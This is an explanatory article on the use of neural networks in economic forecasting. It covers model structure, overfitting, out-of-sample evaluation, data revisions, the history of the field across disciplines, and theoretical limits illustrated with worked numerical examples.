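# Neural networks in economic forecasting: applications, out-of-sample results and recurring weaknesses

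## How a neural network forecasts the economy, and how the forecast is tested

A neural network is a forecasting formula that passes weighted sums of its inputs through nonlinear functions and adds up the results. Its weights are estimated from past data. Economists have used neural networks since the late 1980s to forecast quantities such as inflation, unemployment and the growth of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces), and engineers and computer scientists later began doing so too. Researchers usually compare a network with a linear benchmark, a much simpler model whose forecast is a weighted sum of past values. Most of the research is about whether the network's added complexity makes its forecasts more accurate than the benchmark's.

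The usual targets are real GDP growth (growth adjusted for price changes), inflation, the unemployment rate and industrial production. Forecast horizons are short. Swanson and White (1995), in *A Model Selection Approach to Real-Time Macroeconomic Forecasting*, forecast nine US series one quarter and one year ahead. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, use 130 monthly series to forecast the change in US unemployment, mainly one month ahead. Data are scarce, since thirty years of figures provide 120 observations for a quarterly series such as GDP and 360 for a monthly one. *Inside the black box* (2023), a paper on predicting US recessions, attributes economists' relatively limited use of networks to small samples and infrequent data.

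### From a linear model to a network

The crudest benchmark is the no-change forecast, in which next quarter's value equals the last one. An autoregression, or AR, forecasts a series from a weighted sum of its own past values:

yₜ = μ + φ₁yₜ₋₁ + φ₂yₜ₋₂ + … + φₚyₜ₋ₚ + εₜ

Here yₜ is, say, GDP growth in quarter t, μ is a constant, the φs are the weights on the past p quarters, and εₜ is the part of growth that the formula misses. An AR(4) on quarterly data uses the past year. If an AR(1) has a constant of 1.5 and a weight of 0.3, growth of 2 per cent last quarter gives a forecast of 1.5 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.1 per cent. A vector autoregression (VAR) also uses past values of other series, with one equation for each series. Some forecasters use the name loosely. Swanson and White, for example, fitted separate equations, each with its own choice of other series, and called them VARs for convenience.

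Their network starts from the same ingredients:

f(x) = x′κ + Σⱼ λⱼ G(x′πⱼ), with j running from 1 to q

The list x holds the inputs, which are the number 1, which supplies the constant, and the past values the forecaster has chosen. The first part, x′κ, is a linear model, which multiplies each input by its weight in the list κ and adds up the products. The second part is the network itself, with q hidden units, the nonlinear functions between inputs and output. Hidden unit j computes its own weighted sum of the same inputs, x′πⱼ, and applies the nonlinear function G to the result. The weight λⱼ sets how much that unit adds to or subtracts from the forecast.

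Swanson and White used the logistic function for G, so G(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). It rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1, with a value of 0.007 at z = −5, 0.5 at z = 0 and 0.993 at z = 5. A hidden unit's output therefore stays close to 0 over one range of the inputs, stays close to 1 over another, and changes quickly in between. This is useful if, for example, a rise in interest rates from 2 to 3 per cent barely affects growth while a rise from 6 to 7 per cent cuts it sharply. A linear model with the interest rate as an input has to give both rises the same effect. With enough hidden units, the formula can approximate almost any continuous relationship.

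With no hidden units (q = 0), the sum vanishes and only x′κ remains. The network is then an ordinary linear regression, or an AR if the inputs are past values of the series itself. Because the linear benchmark is a special case of the network, comparing the two is unusually straightforward. Some networks, however, lack the direct links κ from inputs to output. All the information then has to pass through the hidden units, and the network no longer includes the linear model as an exact special case.

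Gonzalez (2000), in *Neural Networks for Macroeconomic Forecasting*, a working paper from Canada's Department of Finance, worked through one forecast by hand. The network had ten inputs, including employment growth, consumer confidence and a change in interest rates, and two hidden units. For G it used the hyperbolic tangent, which has the same S-shape but runs from −1 to 1. For the second quarter of 1998, the function turned the first hidden unit's weighted sum of 1.332 into 0.870 and the second's of −0.700 into −0.604. Multiplied by their λs of 1.45 and 0.604, the two units together added 0.90 to the forecast. The constant and the direct links subtracted 0.60. The network therefore forecast growth of 0.30 per cent, while a linear regression on the same inputs forecast 0.46 per cent. Actual growth was 0.44 per cent. One quarter is not enough to show which model is better. A network's forecast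 consists entirely of arithmetic of this kind, and Gonzalez stressed that the hidden units have no economic meaning of their own.

Other designs vary this scheme. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (2024) uses a network with k hidden units whose only inputs are the last p values of the series being forecast, and calls it NNAR(p,k) by analogy with AR(p). A deep network has several layers of hidden units, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. *Improving Macroeconomic Model Validity and Forecasting Performance with Pooled Country Data* (2022) describes this as nested linear regressions with nonlinear functions between them. A recurrent network processes a series one period at a time and carries the values of its hidden units forward to the next period, so much earlier quarters can affect the forecast without being separate inputs.

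### Fitting the weights

Fitting a model means finding the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors on past data. A formula gives the best weights for a linear regression in one step, but no such formula exists for a network, so software has to search for them. It starts with random weights, then computes the errors and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces them, repeating these two steps hundreds or thousands of times. Backpropagation is the best-known procedure for working out the shifts. The search can end at a set of weights that no small change improves, even though a better set exists. Different random starts therefore give different networks, and different forecasts, from the same data. Gonzalez ran the search from 800 starting points.

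A neural network can easily achieve a small error on past data, so a small error is little evidence that it will forecast well. A network with r inputs, q hidden units and direct links has (r + 1) + q(r + 2) weights. Gonzalez's network had 35 weights, compared with 11 coefficients in the linear regression, and there were 62 quarters of data for fitting. A network with five past values of each of three series as inputs and five hidden units would need 101 weights, but Swanson and White had at most 76 quarters of data for fitting. They warned that such a network would fit the past almost perfectly and forecast disastrously. This problem, called overfitting, occurs when the weights reproduce accidents in the past data that will not recur.

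The most common remedy for overfitting in the early studies was early stopping, which splits the data into three sets. Gonzalez used the 62 quarters from 1978 to mid-1993 as the training set, on which the software adjusted the weights. The next ten quarters were the validation set. After each round of adjustments, the software computed the error on both sets. The training error kept falling throughout the run, but the validation error was lowest after 819 rounds and then rose, so Gonzalez used the weights from round 819. The last ten quarters, from 1996 to mid-1998, were the test set, which Gonzalez set aside to evaluate the finished network.

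The test set has to be separate because the validation set has already been used to choose the winning network. Gonzalez kept whichever of the 800 networks did best on ten validation quarters, and with so many candidates and so few quarters, some of the winner's lead is bound to be luck. Chi and colleagues likewise say that their own validation results benefit from hindsight and are not honest forecasts. However, data set aside for validation or testing cannot be used to fit the weights, and macroeconomists have few quarters to spare.

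Some researchers limit complexity directly. Swanson and White added inputs one at a time, and then hidden units one at a time, only while doing so improved a score that rewards fit and penalises extra weights. The resulting network could have no hidden units. Chi and colleagues added a penalty on large weights to the error that the software minimises, and used the validation period to choose the strength of the penalty and the number of hidden layers, from none to two.

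### Measuring accuracy out of sample

An out-of-sample test compares forecasts with outcomes that were not used to fit or choose the model. The simplest version fits the model once on a fixed stretch of data and then forecasts the rest, as Gonzalez did. Most economists prefer to refit the model as new data arrive, as a working forecaster would. For example, they fit it on data up to the end of 2009 to forecast the first quarter of 2010, then add that quarter's data and refit the model to forecast the second. In an expanding window, which Chi and colleagues used, the starting date stays fixed and the sample grows. In a rolling window, the oldest quarter drops out whenever a new one enters. Swanson and White chose rolling windows in case economic relationships had changed over the decades, and produced 45 forecasts at each horizon for the period from 1982 to 1993. At one quarter ahead, their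 linear models nearly always did best with the longest window, which suggests that the relationships were fairly stable and that discarding old data mostly reduced accuracy.

The most common measure of accuracy is the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared forecast error. It is in the same units as the forecast. Squaring makes an error of 4 points count sixteen times as much as an error of 1 point, so one large error in a recession quarter can determine which model ranks as more accurate.

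An RMSE means little by itself because some series are much harder to forecast than others. Theil's U, in the form used here, divides the model's RMSE by that of the no-change forecast, so a value below 1 means the model was more accurate than the no-change forecast. Gonzalez reports a different measure with a similar name, the "Theil inequality coefficient", which always lies between 0 and 1. A reader who confused the two would think the forecasts were far more accurate than they were.

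Take four invented forecasts of quarterly growth, in per cent, where growth in the quarter before the first one was 2.0:

| Quarter | Actual | Model's forecast | Squared error | No-change forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 0.25 |

The model's squared errors add up to 2.5, so their average is 0.625 and the RMSE is 0.79 percentage points. The no-change forecast's squared errors add up to 6.25, so their average is 1.56 and the RMSE is 1.25 points. Theil's U is 0.79/1.25, or 0.63, so the model's typical error is 37 per cent smaller than the no-change forecast's.

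A central bank may care more about whether growth will rise or fall than about the exact figure. Swanson and White call the share of forecasts that get the direction wrong the confusion rate. In the table, the model forecast that growth would fall from 2.0 to 1.5 in the fourth quarter, but it rose to 2.5. The other three directions were right, so the confusion rate is one in four. In Swanson and White's results, the models with the smallest squared errors generally did not have the fewest wrong directions, because a forecast can be close to the outcome and still be on the wrong side of the previous value.

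The Diebold–Mariano test, which the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, can be used to judge whether the 37 per cent improvement is more than luck. For each quarter it takes the difference between the two forecasts' squared errors, here 0.75, 3.00, 0.75 and −0.75. It then divides the average difference by its estimated standard error, which measures how much that average would vary by chance. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe the test as essentially a robust t-statistic, and attribute its quick success to its simplicity and to the range of error measures it can handle. In the example the average difference is 0.94 and its estimated standard error is 0.67, which gives a statistic of 1.40. Values above about 2 or below about −2 are conventionally considered significant, so this improvement is not, and four forecasts are far too few for the test to be reliable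 anyway.

Forecasts are harder to test at longer horizons. Year-ahead forecasts made every quarter overlap, so one surprise can cause errors in several consecutive forecasts, and the test has to allow for the resulting correlation. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that the estimated variance is frequently negative at realistic sample sizes. The standard test statistic then can't be calculated, because it requires the square root of that estimate.

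### Revised data

The figure for "actual growth", treated so far as settled, is revised repeatedly after it is first published. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, publishes its first estimate about 30 days after a quarter ends, before much of the underlying information has arrived. Further estimates follow at about 60 and 90 days, then an update every autumn and a comprehensive one about every five years, as sources such as tax records come in and methods change (BEA, 2026).

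BEA revised its estimate of GDP growth in the first quarter of 2026 three times. The first estimate was an annual rate of 2.0 per cent. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 1st Quarter 2026* (2026) lowered it to 1.6 per cent, the third estimate raised it to 2.1, and the September update raised it to 2.5. For the third quarter, the October estimate was 3.4 per cent, and BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised it to 4.3. BEA (2026) also announced that the autumn update would revise figures as far back as the start of 2021 for most of its statistics.

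A data vintage is the set of figures as they stood on a given date. Croushore and Stark (2000), in *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Data Bank*, followed growth in the first quarter of 1977 through 93 vintages. It was 5.2 per cent when first published, 7.5 per cent three months later, 9.6 per cent after a revision in late 1980 and 5.0 per cent by 2000. That quarter is an extreme case, but revisions are routine. By BEA's count, the average change from the first to the third estimate between 2000 and 2024 was 0.52 percentage points, and the changes have become smaller since 2014. BEA (2023) put the average revision from the first estimate to the latest at 1.2 points, and reported that the early estimates show the correct direction of change 95 per cent of the time. Early estimates may therefore be good enough for judging whether the economy is growing, but they are less reliable for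 comparing two models that differ by a few tenths of a point.

*Forecasting with Real-Time Macroeconomic Data* (Croushore, 2005) describes three ways that data revisions can affect an AR model's forecast. Most directly, they change the inputs. In the AR(1) above, growth of 3.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 gives a fourth-quarter forecast of 2.52 per cent, while growth of 4.3 per cent gives 2.79 per cent. Revisions to past data also change the fitted weights, and they can change the choice of model, such as how many past quarters to include. All three also apply to a neural network, which has more weights to fit and more design choices to make.

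A researcher who uses today's figures to "forecast" the 1990s is running a different test from the one forecasters faced at the time. The revised figures contain later information, so using them is a form of data leakage, even if the researcher keeps the test quarters out of the training data. Croushore gives the example of the US index of leading indicators, a composite meant to give early warning of recessions. In the version published in September 1974, ten months after a recession had begun, the index was still rising fairly steadily. In the December 1989 version, it turns down before that recession. In the meantime, the Commerce Department had revised the data and, more importantly, rebuilt the index because it had missed the recession. Anyone testing the index on the 1989 figures would wrongly conclude that it had given early warning.

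Croushore and Stark built the *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia so that models could be tested on the data forecasters had at the time. According to Croushore, the work was prompted by a series of new models whose developers said they beat the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll. The developers had tested these models on revised data, which the survey's participants did not have when they made their forecasts. The data set stores snapshots of the main US series, with vintages going back to November 1965, and the bank still updates it every month. Researchers can use it to fit a model for each forecast date on the figures available then. They must still choose which later figure to count as the outcome, and studies differ on this.

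Swanson and White compiled their data by hand, copying the first figure published for each quarter from every monthly issue of the government's *Survey of Current Business* from 1960 to 1993. This kept later information out, but it also left out revisions that a forecaster at the time would already have had. Thirty years later, Chi and colleagues fitted their networks only on months before those being forecast, but state that they did not allow for data revisions. Croushore notes that the consumer price index changes very little after publication, whereas corporate profits change dramatically. A test on revised data is therefore closer to a forecaster's real task for consumer price inflation than for profits or GDP.

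## How neural networks came into economic forecasting

Neural networks existed for about thirty years before economists took them up. *Artificial Neural Networks*, Kuan's encyclopedia entry for economists, traces them to a 1943 model of nerve cells by McCulloch and Pitts and to Rosenblatt's "perceptron" of 1958. A 1964 thesis used a related linear device to forecast the weather. Few others followed, because the early networks could do little, computers were slow and researchers had no practical way to fit the weights of hidden units. Backpropagation gave them one after Rumelhart and colleagues popularised it in 1986, and computing was also becoming cheaper. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, hedge fund managers began to try networks in trading in the mid-1980s.

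### Chaotic series and share prices, 1987 to 1990

*Nonlinear Signal Processing Using Neural Networks* (Lapedes and Farber, 1987) reported one of the earliest tests of neural networks on time series. Lapedes and Farber, who worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, forecast numbers that a computer had generated from fixed rules, and used no economic data. Their readers were engineers who already forecast signals with a weighted sum of past values. They pointed out that this linear method is a network without hidden units, then added hidden units and fitted the weights by backpropagation.

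In Lapedes and Farber's simplest series, each value x is followed by 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3, the series runs 0.84, 0.54, 0.99, 0.02. It is chaotic, meaning that it looks random although each value determines the next exactly. A linear forecast from the current value is useless, because the rule gives the same next value for 0.3 as for 0.7, and a straight line fitted to many pairs of successive values comes out flat. Lapedes and Farber fitted a network with five hidden units to 1,000 such pairs and then forecast 500 further points, one step ahead. The RMSE was 0.00014 of the series' standard deviation. On a more complicated chaotic series, from the Mackey–Glass equation, they reported forecasts orders of magnitude more accurate than those of linear and polynomial methods.

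No economic series is as convenient as this one, which followed a fixed rule and contained no noise. Collecting 1,000 quarterly observations would also take 250 years. But daily share returns look random too, and finding a hidden rule in them would be worth a great deal of money.

In *Economic prediction using neural networks* (1988), Halbert White applied neural networks to the daily returns on IBM shares, looking for patterns that a linear model would miss. White was an econometrician at the University of California, San Diego, already well known for the method of calculating standard errors that carries his name. According to UC San Diego's *A Celebration of the Life of Halbert L. White, Jr*, his first published article in econometrics was about using least squares to approximate an unknown regression function, which is also what a forecaster does when fitting a network.

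Chi and colleagues describe the gains over linear forecasts in this period as limited, both for the share prices that White studied and for the exchange rates that Diebold and Nason studied in 1990. White concluded that statistical inference was more important with economic data than it had been in other uses of networks, and that the standard procedures for fitting the weights needed changes. Much of his later work on networks developed methods for that inference.

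### Putting networks into econometric terms, 1990 to 1994

Economists were slow to follow. Kuan and Liu (1993), in *Forecasting Exchange Rates Using Feedforward and Recurrent Neural Networks*, could still write that there were only a few applications in economics, although the proceedings of the neural-network conferences were full of applications to other fields. One obstacle was vocabulary. Cognitive and computer scientists had developed networks, and they had their own words for things that econometricians did every day. Kuan's encyclopedia entry supplies most of the translations:

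| Neural-network term | Econometric term |
|---|---|
| Target | Dependent variable |
| Input | Explanatory variable |
| Bias | Constant |
| Learning or training | Estimating the parameters |
| On-line learning | Recursive estimation, which updates the estimates as each observation arrives |

Kuan and White (1992) made this translation standard with *Artificial neural networks: an econometric perspective*, a 90-page discussion paper from San Diego. *Econometric Reviews* published it in 1994 along with comments from other researchers, which Kuan and White (1994) answered in *Reply to Comments*. In *Forecasting GDP Growth Using Artificial Neural Networks*, Tkacz and Hu (1999) called the 1992 paper probably the definitive introduction of networks to econometrics, and Gonzalez based much of his explanation of networks on it.

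The usual standard errors for a regression assume that the formula is right and only its coefficients are unknown. A network is a general-purpose approximation, so its formula is almost certainly wrong in detail, and the usual standard errors do not apply to its weights. Gonzalez, citing Kuan and White, explains that testing hypotheses about the weights requires the theory of least squares for misspecified models, which White helped develop in the early 1980s. Kuan and Liu report that Kuan and White also proved that a version of the network researchers' step-by-step fitting is as accurate in large samples as nonlinear least squares, a method econometricians already trusted.

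In the same issue of *Econometric Reviews*, Maasoumi, Khotanzad and Abaye (1994) of Southern Methodist University published *Artificial neural networks for some macroeconomic series*, in which they fitted networks to 14 annual US series that Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser had made famous in 1982. Nelson and Plosser had argued that nearly all of these series have a unit root, which means that a shock such as a recession permanently shifts the level of the series. Tkacz and Hu report that the networks modelled all 14 series well, which they take as strong evidence against unit roots. They note that Pierre Perron had reached a similar conclusion by allowing for one or two sudden breaks in the trend.

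A good fit is weak evidence about whether a series has a unit root. The longest of the 14 series has only 111 annual figures, and a network with enough hidden units can follow almost any series of that length, with or without a unit root. Maasoumi and colleagues subtitled their paper "a first report", and it still matters mainly because it brought networks into a debate that macroeconomists already cared about.

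### Three communities and their standards of proof

By the mid-1990s, three groups of researchers were forecasting economic series with networks, and each judged success differently.

Econometricians asked whether a network beat a simple benchmark by more than chance would explain. Kuan and Liu, for example, studied five exchange rates. They had 1,245 daily observations and kept back the last 50, 100 or 150 for testing. Their benchmark was the random walk, which forecasts no change. They tested whether the difference in squared errors was statistically significant, and compared the forecasts of direction with coin tosses. With 50 forecasts, a network had to get more than 61.6 per cent of the directions right to pass at the 5 per cent level.

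Kuan and Liu also tried to remove the researcher's discretion in choosing a network, which they saw as a fault of earlier work, including White's. They fitted networks with one to six past values and two to six hidden units, and scored each by its average squared error on forecasts made with weights fitted only to earlier days. They used the three best-scoring networks in the final test. Swanson and White then applied a stricter econometric standard by using the figures as first published.

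Computer scientists were more interested in whether a new technique reduced the error on a shared test. John Moody of the Oregon Graduate Institute described several years of work on US industrial production in *Economic Forecasting* (Moody, 1995), a keynote talk at a neural-network symposium in Taiwan. In the standard test, each model was trained on data from 1950 to 1979 and scored on data from January 1980 to January 1990. Moody used this test to compare methods for removing unneeded inputs, limiting the size of the weights and averaging the forecasts of several networks. He reported that networks were more accurate than linear models.

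A fixed test makes techniques easy to compare, but it has drawbacks for judging forecasts. The two recessions in Moody's test period both fell in its first three years, so a few unusual months could have a large effect on the ranking. Moody also charted the error in the 1980s for training windows of 5, 7, 10, 15 and 20 years, and called the ten-year window the best on that basis. Choosing a window this way uses the test set for validation. In one comparison, Moody called an improvement statistically significant because it was large relative to the variation among 11 networks. This makes luck in the fitting an unlikely explanation, but it does not show that the improvement would recur in another decade, which is closer to what econometricians wanted to know.

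The third group worked in operational research and business forecasting, and forecast retail sales, electricity demand and call-centre traffic as well as economic indicators. It took its standards from a longer tradition of comparing forecasting methods. Kourentzes and Crone (2010), in *Advances in forecasting with artificial neural networks*, list the main requirements, several of which come from an earlier review by Monica Adya and Fred Collopy. Researchers should compare the network with well-accepted benchmarks, test it on outcomes it has not seen, make a reasonable number of forecasts, check that performance is stable, and record every design choice so that others can repeat the work. Many published papers did not meet these requirements.

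The groups cited one another, but unevenly. Moody's references include econometricians such as Clive Granger and James Hamilton, and he mentioned Swanson and White's work in the year it appeared. Kuan and Liu drew on the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman for their recurrent networks. The catalogue record for Maasoumi and colleagues' paper lists 17 references, only two of them from neural-network or engineering publications. White co-wrote one and Khotanzad the other. Tkacz and Hu left Moody's forecasts out of their review of earlier work, although industrial production is closely related to the GDP growth they were forecasting, while Gonzalez cited them a year later. In 2010 Kourentzes and Crone still described research on forecasting with networks as largely disconnected.

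### Official interest and the turn to linear methods, 1999 to 2010

The Canadian government was an early user of neural networks. Tkacz and Hu worked at the Bank of Canada, where the models that forecast growth from interest rates and money supply had been almost entirely linear. They tried networks partly because economists since Milton Friedman had suspected that tightening monetary policy slows growth more than loosening it speeds it up. Gonzalez's study at the Department of Finance followed in 2000. Both papers described the field as young, and Tkacz and Hu wrote that research on networks in economics had grown quickly over the previous five years but was still scarce in macroeconomics.

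It remained scarce for some time. James Stock and Mark Watson included networks in *A Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Univariate Models*, which tried 49 methods on 215 monthly US series, but the forecasting method they became best known for was linear. Economists could now download a hundred or more monthly series and needed a way to use them all without overfitting. A network was poorly suited to this, since one with 130 inputs, five hidden units and direct links has 791 weights by the formula in the previous section.

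Stock and Watson, and separately Mario Forni and colleagues, answered with factor models. A factor model compresses the whole set of series into a few weighted averages, called factors, that capture most of their common movement. The forecaster then runs an ordinary linear regression on the factors. With three factors, this regression has only three weights and a constant to estimate. The method works because most macroeconomic series rise and fall together over the business cycle.

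The alternative was shrinkage, which keeps all the series but holds their weights down. Its simplest form, ridge regression, chooses the weights that minimise

Σ (forecast error)² + λ Σ (weight)²

where a larger λ pulls the weights closer to zero. De Mol and colleagues showed in 2008 that, when the series are strongly correlated, ridge regression becomes equivalent to a factor model in large samples. Economists therefore had two linear methods that handled large data sets and gave similar forecasts. Chi and colleagues give three reasons why most applications in the 2000s stayed linear: linear models forecast well, they were easier to interpret, and nonlinear models with many inputs took too much computing for the small gains that researchers had found.

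Neural-network researchers had been using the ridge penalty for years under the name "weight decay". In a 1995 talk, Moody traced it both to a 1986 paper co-written by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and to the statisticians who had introduced ridge regression in 1970. Economists therefore set aside the hidden units in the 2000s, while the main method for controlling them became a standard part of linear forecasting.

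Business forecasters, by contrast, stayed interested in neural networks. Kourentzes and Crone searched eight journals in forecasting, operational research and management science, and found that the number of papers on forecasting with networks rose between 1992 and mid-2009, with a peak every four or five years. They analysed 126 such papers, 28 per cent of the 449 papers on neural networks in those journals. More than three-quarters appeared in three of the journals, two on forecasting and one on operational research. Their breakdown by data frequency includes only 18 macroeconomic papers, four of which used quarterly data.

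### New journals and the return through deep learning

Some economists tried to combine factor models with neural networks. Giovannelli's (2010) doctoral thesis at the University of Rome Tor Vergata, *Nonlinear Forecasting Using a Large Number of Predictors*, used a factor model to summarise the data and a neural network to forecast from the factors. Marco Lippi, one of the economists who had developed factor models, advised the thesis.

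During the 2010s, neural network forecasts of GDP growth also became common in engineering, physics and business journals. Many of these papers judged a network by how closely its output matched the data, without the benchmarks and significance tests that econometricians expected. Kourentzes and Crone's count doesn't cover these papers, since it ended in 2009 and left out engineering journals, which carried many applications to weather and biology.

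Macroeconomists returned to neural networks from about 2017, after deep learning had succeeded in fields such as image and speech recognition. Chi and colleagues credit faster computers and more efficient algorithms, which made it practical to fit deep networks to large sets of time series. *Deep Learning Macroeconomics* (2022) presents White's IBM study as the start of a continuous tradition, and in 2024 the International Monetary Fund used deep networks to study how well financial conditions predict economic risks. Some of the researchers involved had earlier favoured linear methods. Domenico Giannone, a co-author of Chi and colleagues' paper, had worked with De Mol on ridge regression.

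The old division between disciplines persists. Chi and colleagues write that researchers sometimes overlook the links between machine learning and earlier macroeconomic forecasting, so some economists see the new methods as reinventions and others as entirely new. Since 2023, researchers have begun to test pretrained time-series models, which are large networks trained on many series and then applied to a new one with little or no further fitting.

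## What theory promises, and why short economic series get in the way

The theoretical case for neural networks rests on a proof by Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks Are Universal Approximators*, that a network with one hidden layer can approximate practically any function of its inputs as closely as desired, given enough hidden units. White, an econometrician, had already tried networks on IBM's share returns.

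The case of a single input shows why this works. A logistic hidden unit with large weights is almost a step, close to 0 below some threshold and close to 1 above it. Subtracting a second unit whose step comes slightly later leaves a narrow block, and λ sets the block's height. Enough blocks side by side can approximate any curve, as the bars of a chart can. This construction becomes impractical with more inputs, since ten blocks per input means 100 blocks for two inputs and a trillion for twelve. Real networks usually need far fewer units, but the theorem does not give the number needed for any particular problem.

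The theorem guarantees that good weights exist for a given function, but it does not provide a way to find them. It also does not address the forecaster's problem of estimating an unknown function from a limited number of noisy observations. In *The Effective Number of Parameters*, Moody points out that a network of any fixed size will generally miss the true function by some amount, and that forecasters have to use rules of thumb to find a suitable size because they cannot try every design.

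### Why a better fit need not mean a better forecast

Another argument for networks, which doesn't rely on a theorem, is that a network with direct links contains the linear model. Setting every λ to zero leaves only x′κ, so it seems that the network cannot do worse than the linear model.

The network's smallest possible sum of squared errors on past data is no larger than the linear model's, because setting every λ to zero gives the linear model. The network can still forecast worse, however. If the true relationship is linear, the best λs for forecasting are all zero, but the λs that best fit the past almost never are, because some bend in the curve will happen to match the noise.

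Statisticians describe the trade-off by splitting the expected squared forecast error into three parts:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the part of the outcome that cannot be forecast from the inputs. Bias is the average error that results from a formula with the wrong shape, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. Variance measures how much the forecast would change if the model were fitted to another sample of the same length with different random shocks. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) analysed networks in these terms in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*. Adding hidden units lowers the bias but usually raises the variance, which the nesting argument does not account for.

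The variance a network adds depends on how many weights it has. By the formula in the first section, a network with direct links, twelve inputs and five hidden units needs 83 weights: 65 inside the hidden units, 5 λs and 13 direct links. Thirty years of quarterly data provide 120 observations, or about 1.4 per weight. A linear regression on the same inputs has 13 coefficients and about nine observations for each. If the forecaster sets aside 20 quarters for validation and 20 for testing, only 80 remain for training, fewer than the network's weights. Gonzalez's smaller network had only slightly more observations per weight.

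As a rough guide, fitting k coefficients by least squares to n observations adds variance equal to k/n of the noise variance. With 120 monthly observations, this is 11 per cent for the linear regression's 13 coefficients and 69 per cent for the network's 83. The network then forecasts better only if the linear model's squared bias exceeds 58 per cent of the noise variance. With 360 observations, the threshold falls to 19 per cent. The k/n rule understates the added variance when k is close to n, and overstates it for a network fitted with early stopping or a penalty on large weights. But it shows why a real nonlinearity can be too small for estimating it to improve forecasts.

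### Networks on the airline data

Faraway and Chatfield (1998), in *Time series forecasting with neural networks*, tried networks on a textbook series, the monthly number of international airline passengers from 1949 to 1960. The series has a clear upward trend and strong seasonal pattern. They used networks without direct links, fitted them to the first eleven years, and forecast the last twelve months.

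Faraway and Chatfield had trouble fitting their networks before they made any forecasts. The search for weights worked when they divided the passenger figures by 100, but ran into difficulty when they divided by 1,000. One small network had two inputs, the previous month and the same month a year earlier, and two hidden units, so it had only nine weights. From different random starts, the search ended at seven different local minima, sets of weights that no small change would improve. The one with the best fit did not give the best forecasts. The λs of the two hidden units were −0.14 and 16.10 at one minimum and 6.73 and 5.32 at another, so they advised against interpreting the weights. They fitted every later network from at least 50 starts and kept the best fit.

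The table shows some of their results, converted to RMSEs in thousands of passengers a month. A lag of 12 is the figure for the same month a year earlier. They applied the Box–Jenkins model, a standard linear method, to the logarithm of the series.

| Model | Weights | RMSE, fitted months | RMSE, forecast months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, lags 1–4, 2 hidden units | 13 | 25 | 221 |
| Network, lags 1–13, 4 hidden units | 61 | 5 | 59 |
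| Network, lags 1, 2 and 12, 4 hidden units | 21 | 13 | 75 |
| Network, lags 1, 2 and 12, 2 hidden units | 11 | 13 | 17 |
| Network, lags 1, 12 and 13, 1 hidden unit | 6 | 10 | 17 |
| Linear regression, lags 1, 12 and 13 | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| Box–Jenkins model | 2 | 10 | 18 |

The network with 61 weights had by far the best fit, but its forecast errors were more than three times those of a linear regression with four coefficients. Akaike's information criterion, a common score for choosing models, still selected this network. It adds 2 points per weight to a measure of the fitting error, and lower totals are better. The Bayesian information criterion, which adds nearly 6 points per weight on a series of this length, selected the network with six weights.

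The network with 21 weights failed for a different reason: its fitted curve bent to follow the middle of the data, which made its forecasts too low when passenger numbers were high. Networks generally have trouble forecasting beyond the range of their training data because the logistic function flattens out at both ends. A network without direct links cannot forecast above a ceiling set by its constant and its λs, while one with direct links continues along a straight line whose slope has not been checked in that range. GDP growth does not trend upward as passenger numbers do, but a recession deeper than any in the training data creates the same problem.

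Faraway and Chatfield found that the better networks were nearly linear over the range where most of the data lay, which explains why the regression did just as well. When they extended the test to 18 months, no network forecast as accurately as the Box–Jenkins model. They acknowledged that 12 or 18 forecasts of one series are too few to rank the methods in general. They also chose not to use weight penalties, which would probably have helped the larger networks most.

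### Weights that the data cannot determine

Some of the ambiguity in a network's weights is harmless. Swapping two hidden units doesn't change the forecast, so a network with five of them has at least 120 equivalent sets of weights. The problem is more serious when a hidden unit's λ is zero or close to it, because the weights inside that unit then have little or no effect on the forecast and the data contain little or no information about them.

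Thielbar and Dickey (2011), in *Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, studied how often such problems occur in the simplest possible case, with one past value and one hidden unit:

yₜ = α + ρyₜ₋₁ + λ tanh(γ(yₜ₋₁ − c)) + eₜ

Here c is the value of y at which the S-curve is steepest, and the noise eₜ has variance 1. They generated series from this formula, so they knew the true weights. Each series had 1,000 observations, equivalent to 250 years of quarterly data.

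In one example, α = 4, ρ = 0.2, γ = 1, c = −4 and λ = −8. The series moved back and forth across the bend in the curve, and an AR(1) had a mean squared error 2.77 higher than the true formula's. When only λ was changed, to 8, the series settled around 15, where the curve is flat, and the AR(1)'s error was less than 0.001 higher than the true formula's. A longer sample would hardly help in this second case, because the series almost never goes near the bend. For the same reason, it is hard to estimate how very high inflation behaves in an economy that has not had it for decades.

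Thielbar and Dickey dropped the half of their cases in which an AR(1) model did about as well as the true model, then fitted the correct formula to about 96,000 series from the rest. Even when the search started from the true weights, it reported success with plausible estimates only 81 per cent of the time. Choosing the starting weights by a simple rule based on features of the data, such as the median, did slightly better, at 85 per cent. Adding a search over many starting values for ρ, a common practice, reduced the figure to 57 per cent.

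Searches sometimes reported failure even when the fit was good. Those that started from the true weights nearly always ended with a mean squared error close to 1, the variance of the noise. The simple rule usually did as well, but it occasionally did so badly that its mean squared error was 4.94 higher on average. Thielbar and Dickey cite a proof by Don Hush that fitting even one such unit is NP-hard, which means no known method is guaranteed to find the best weights in a reasonable time on every problem.

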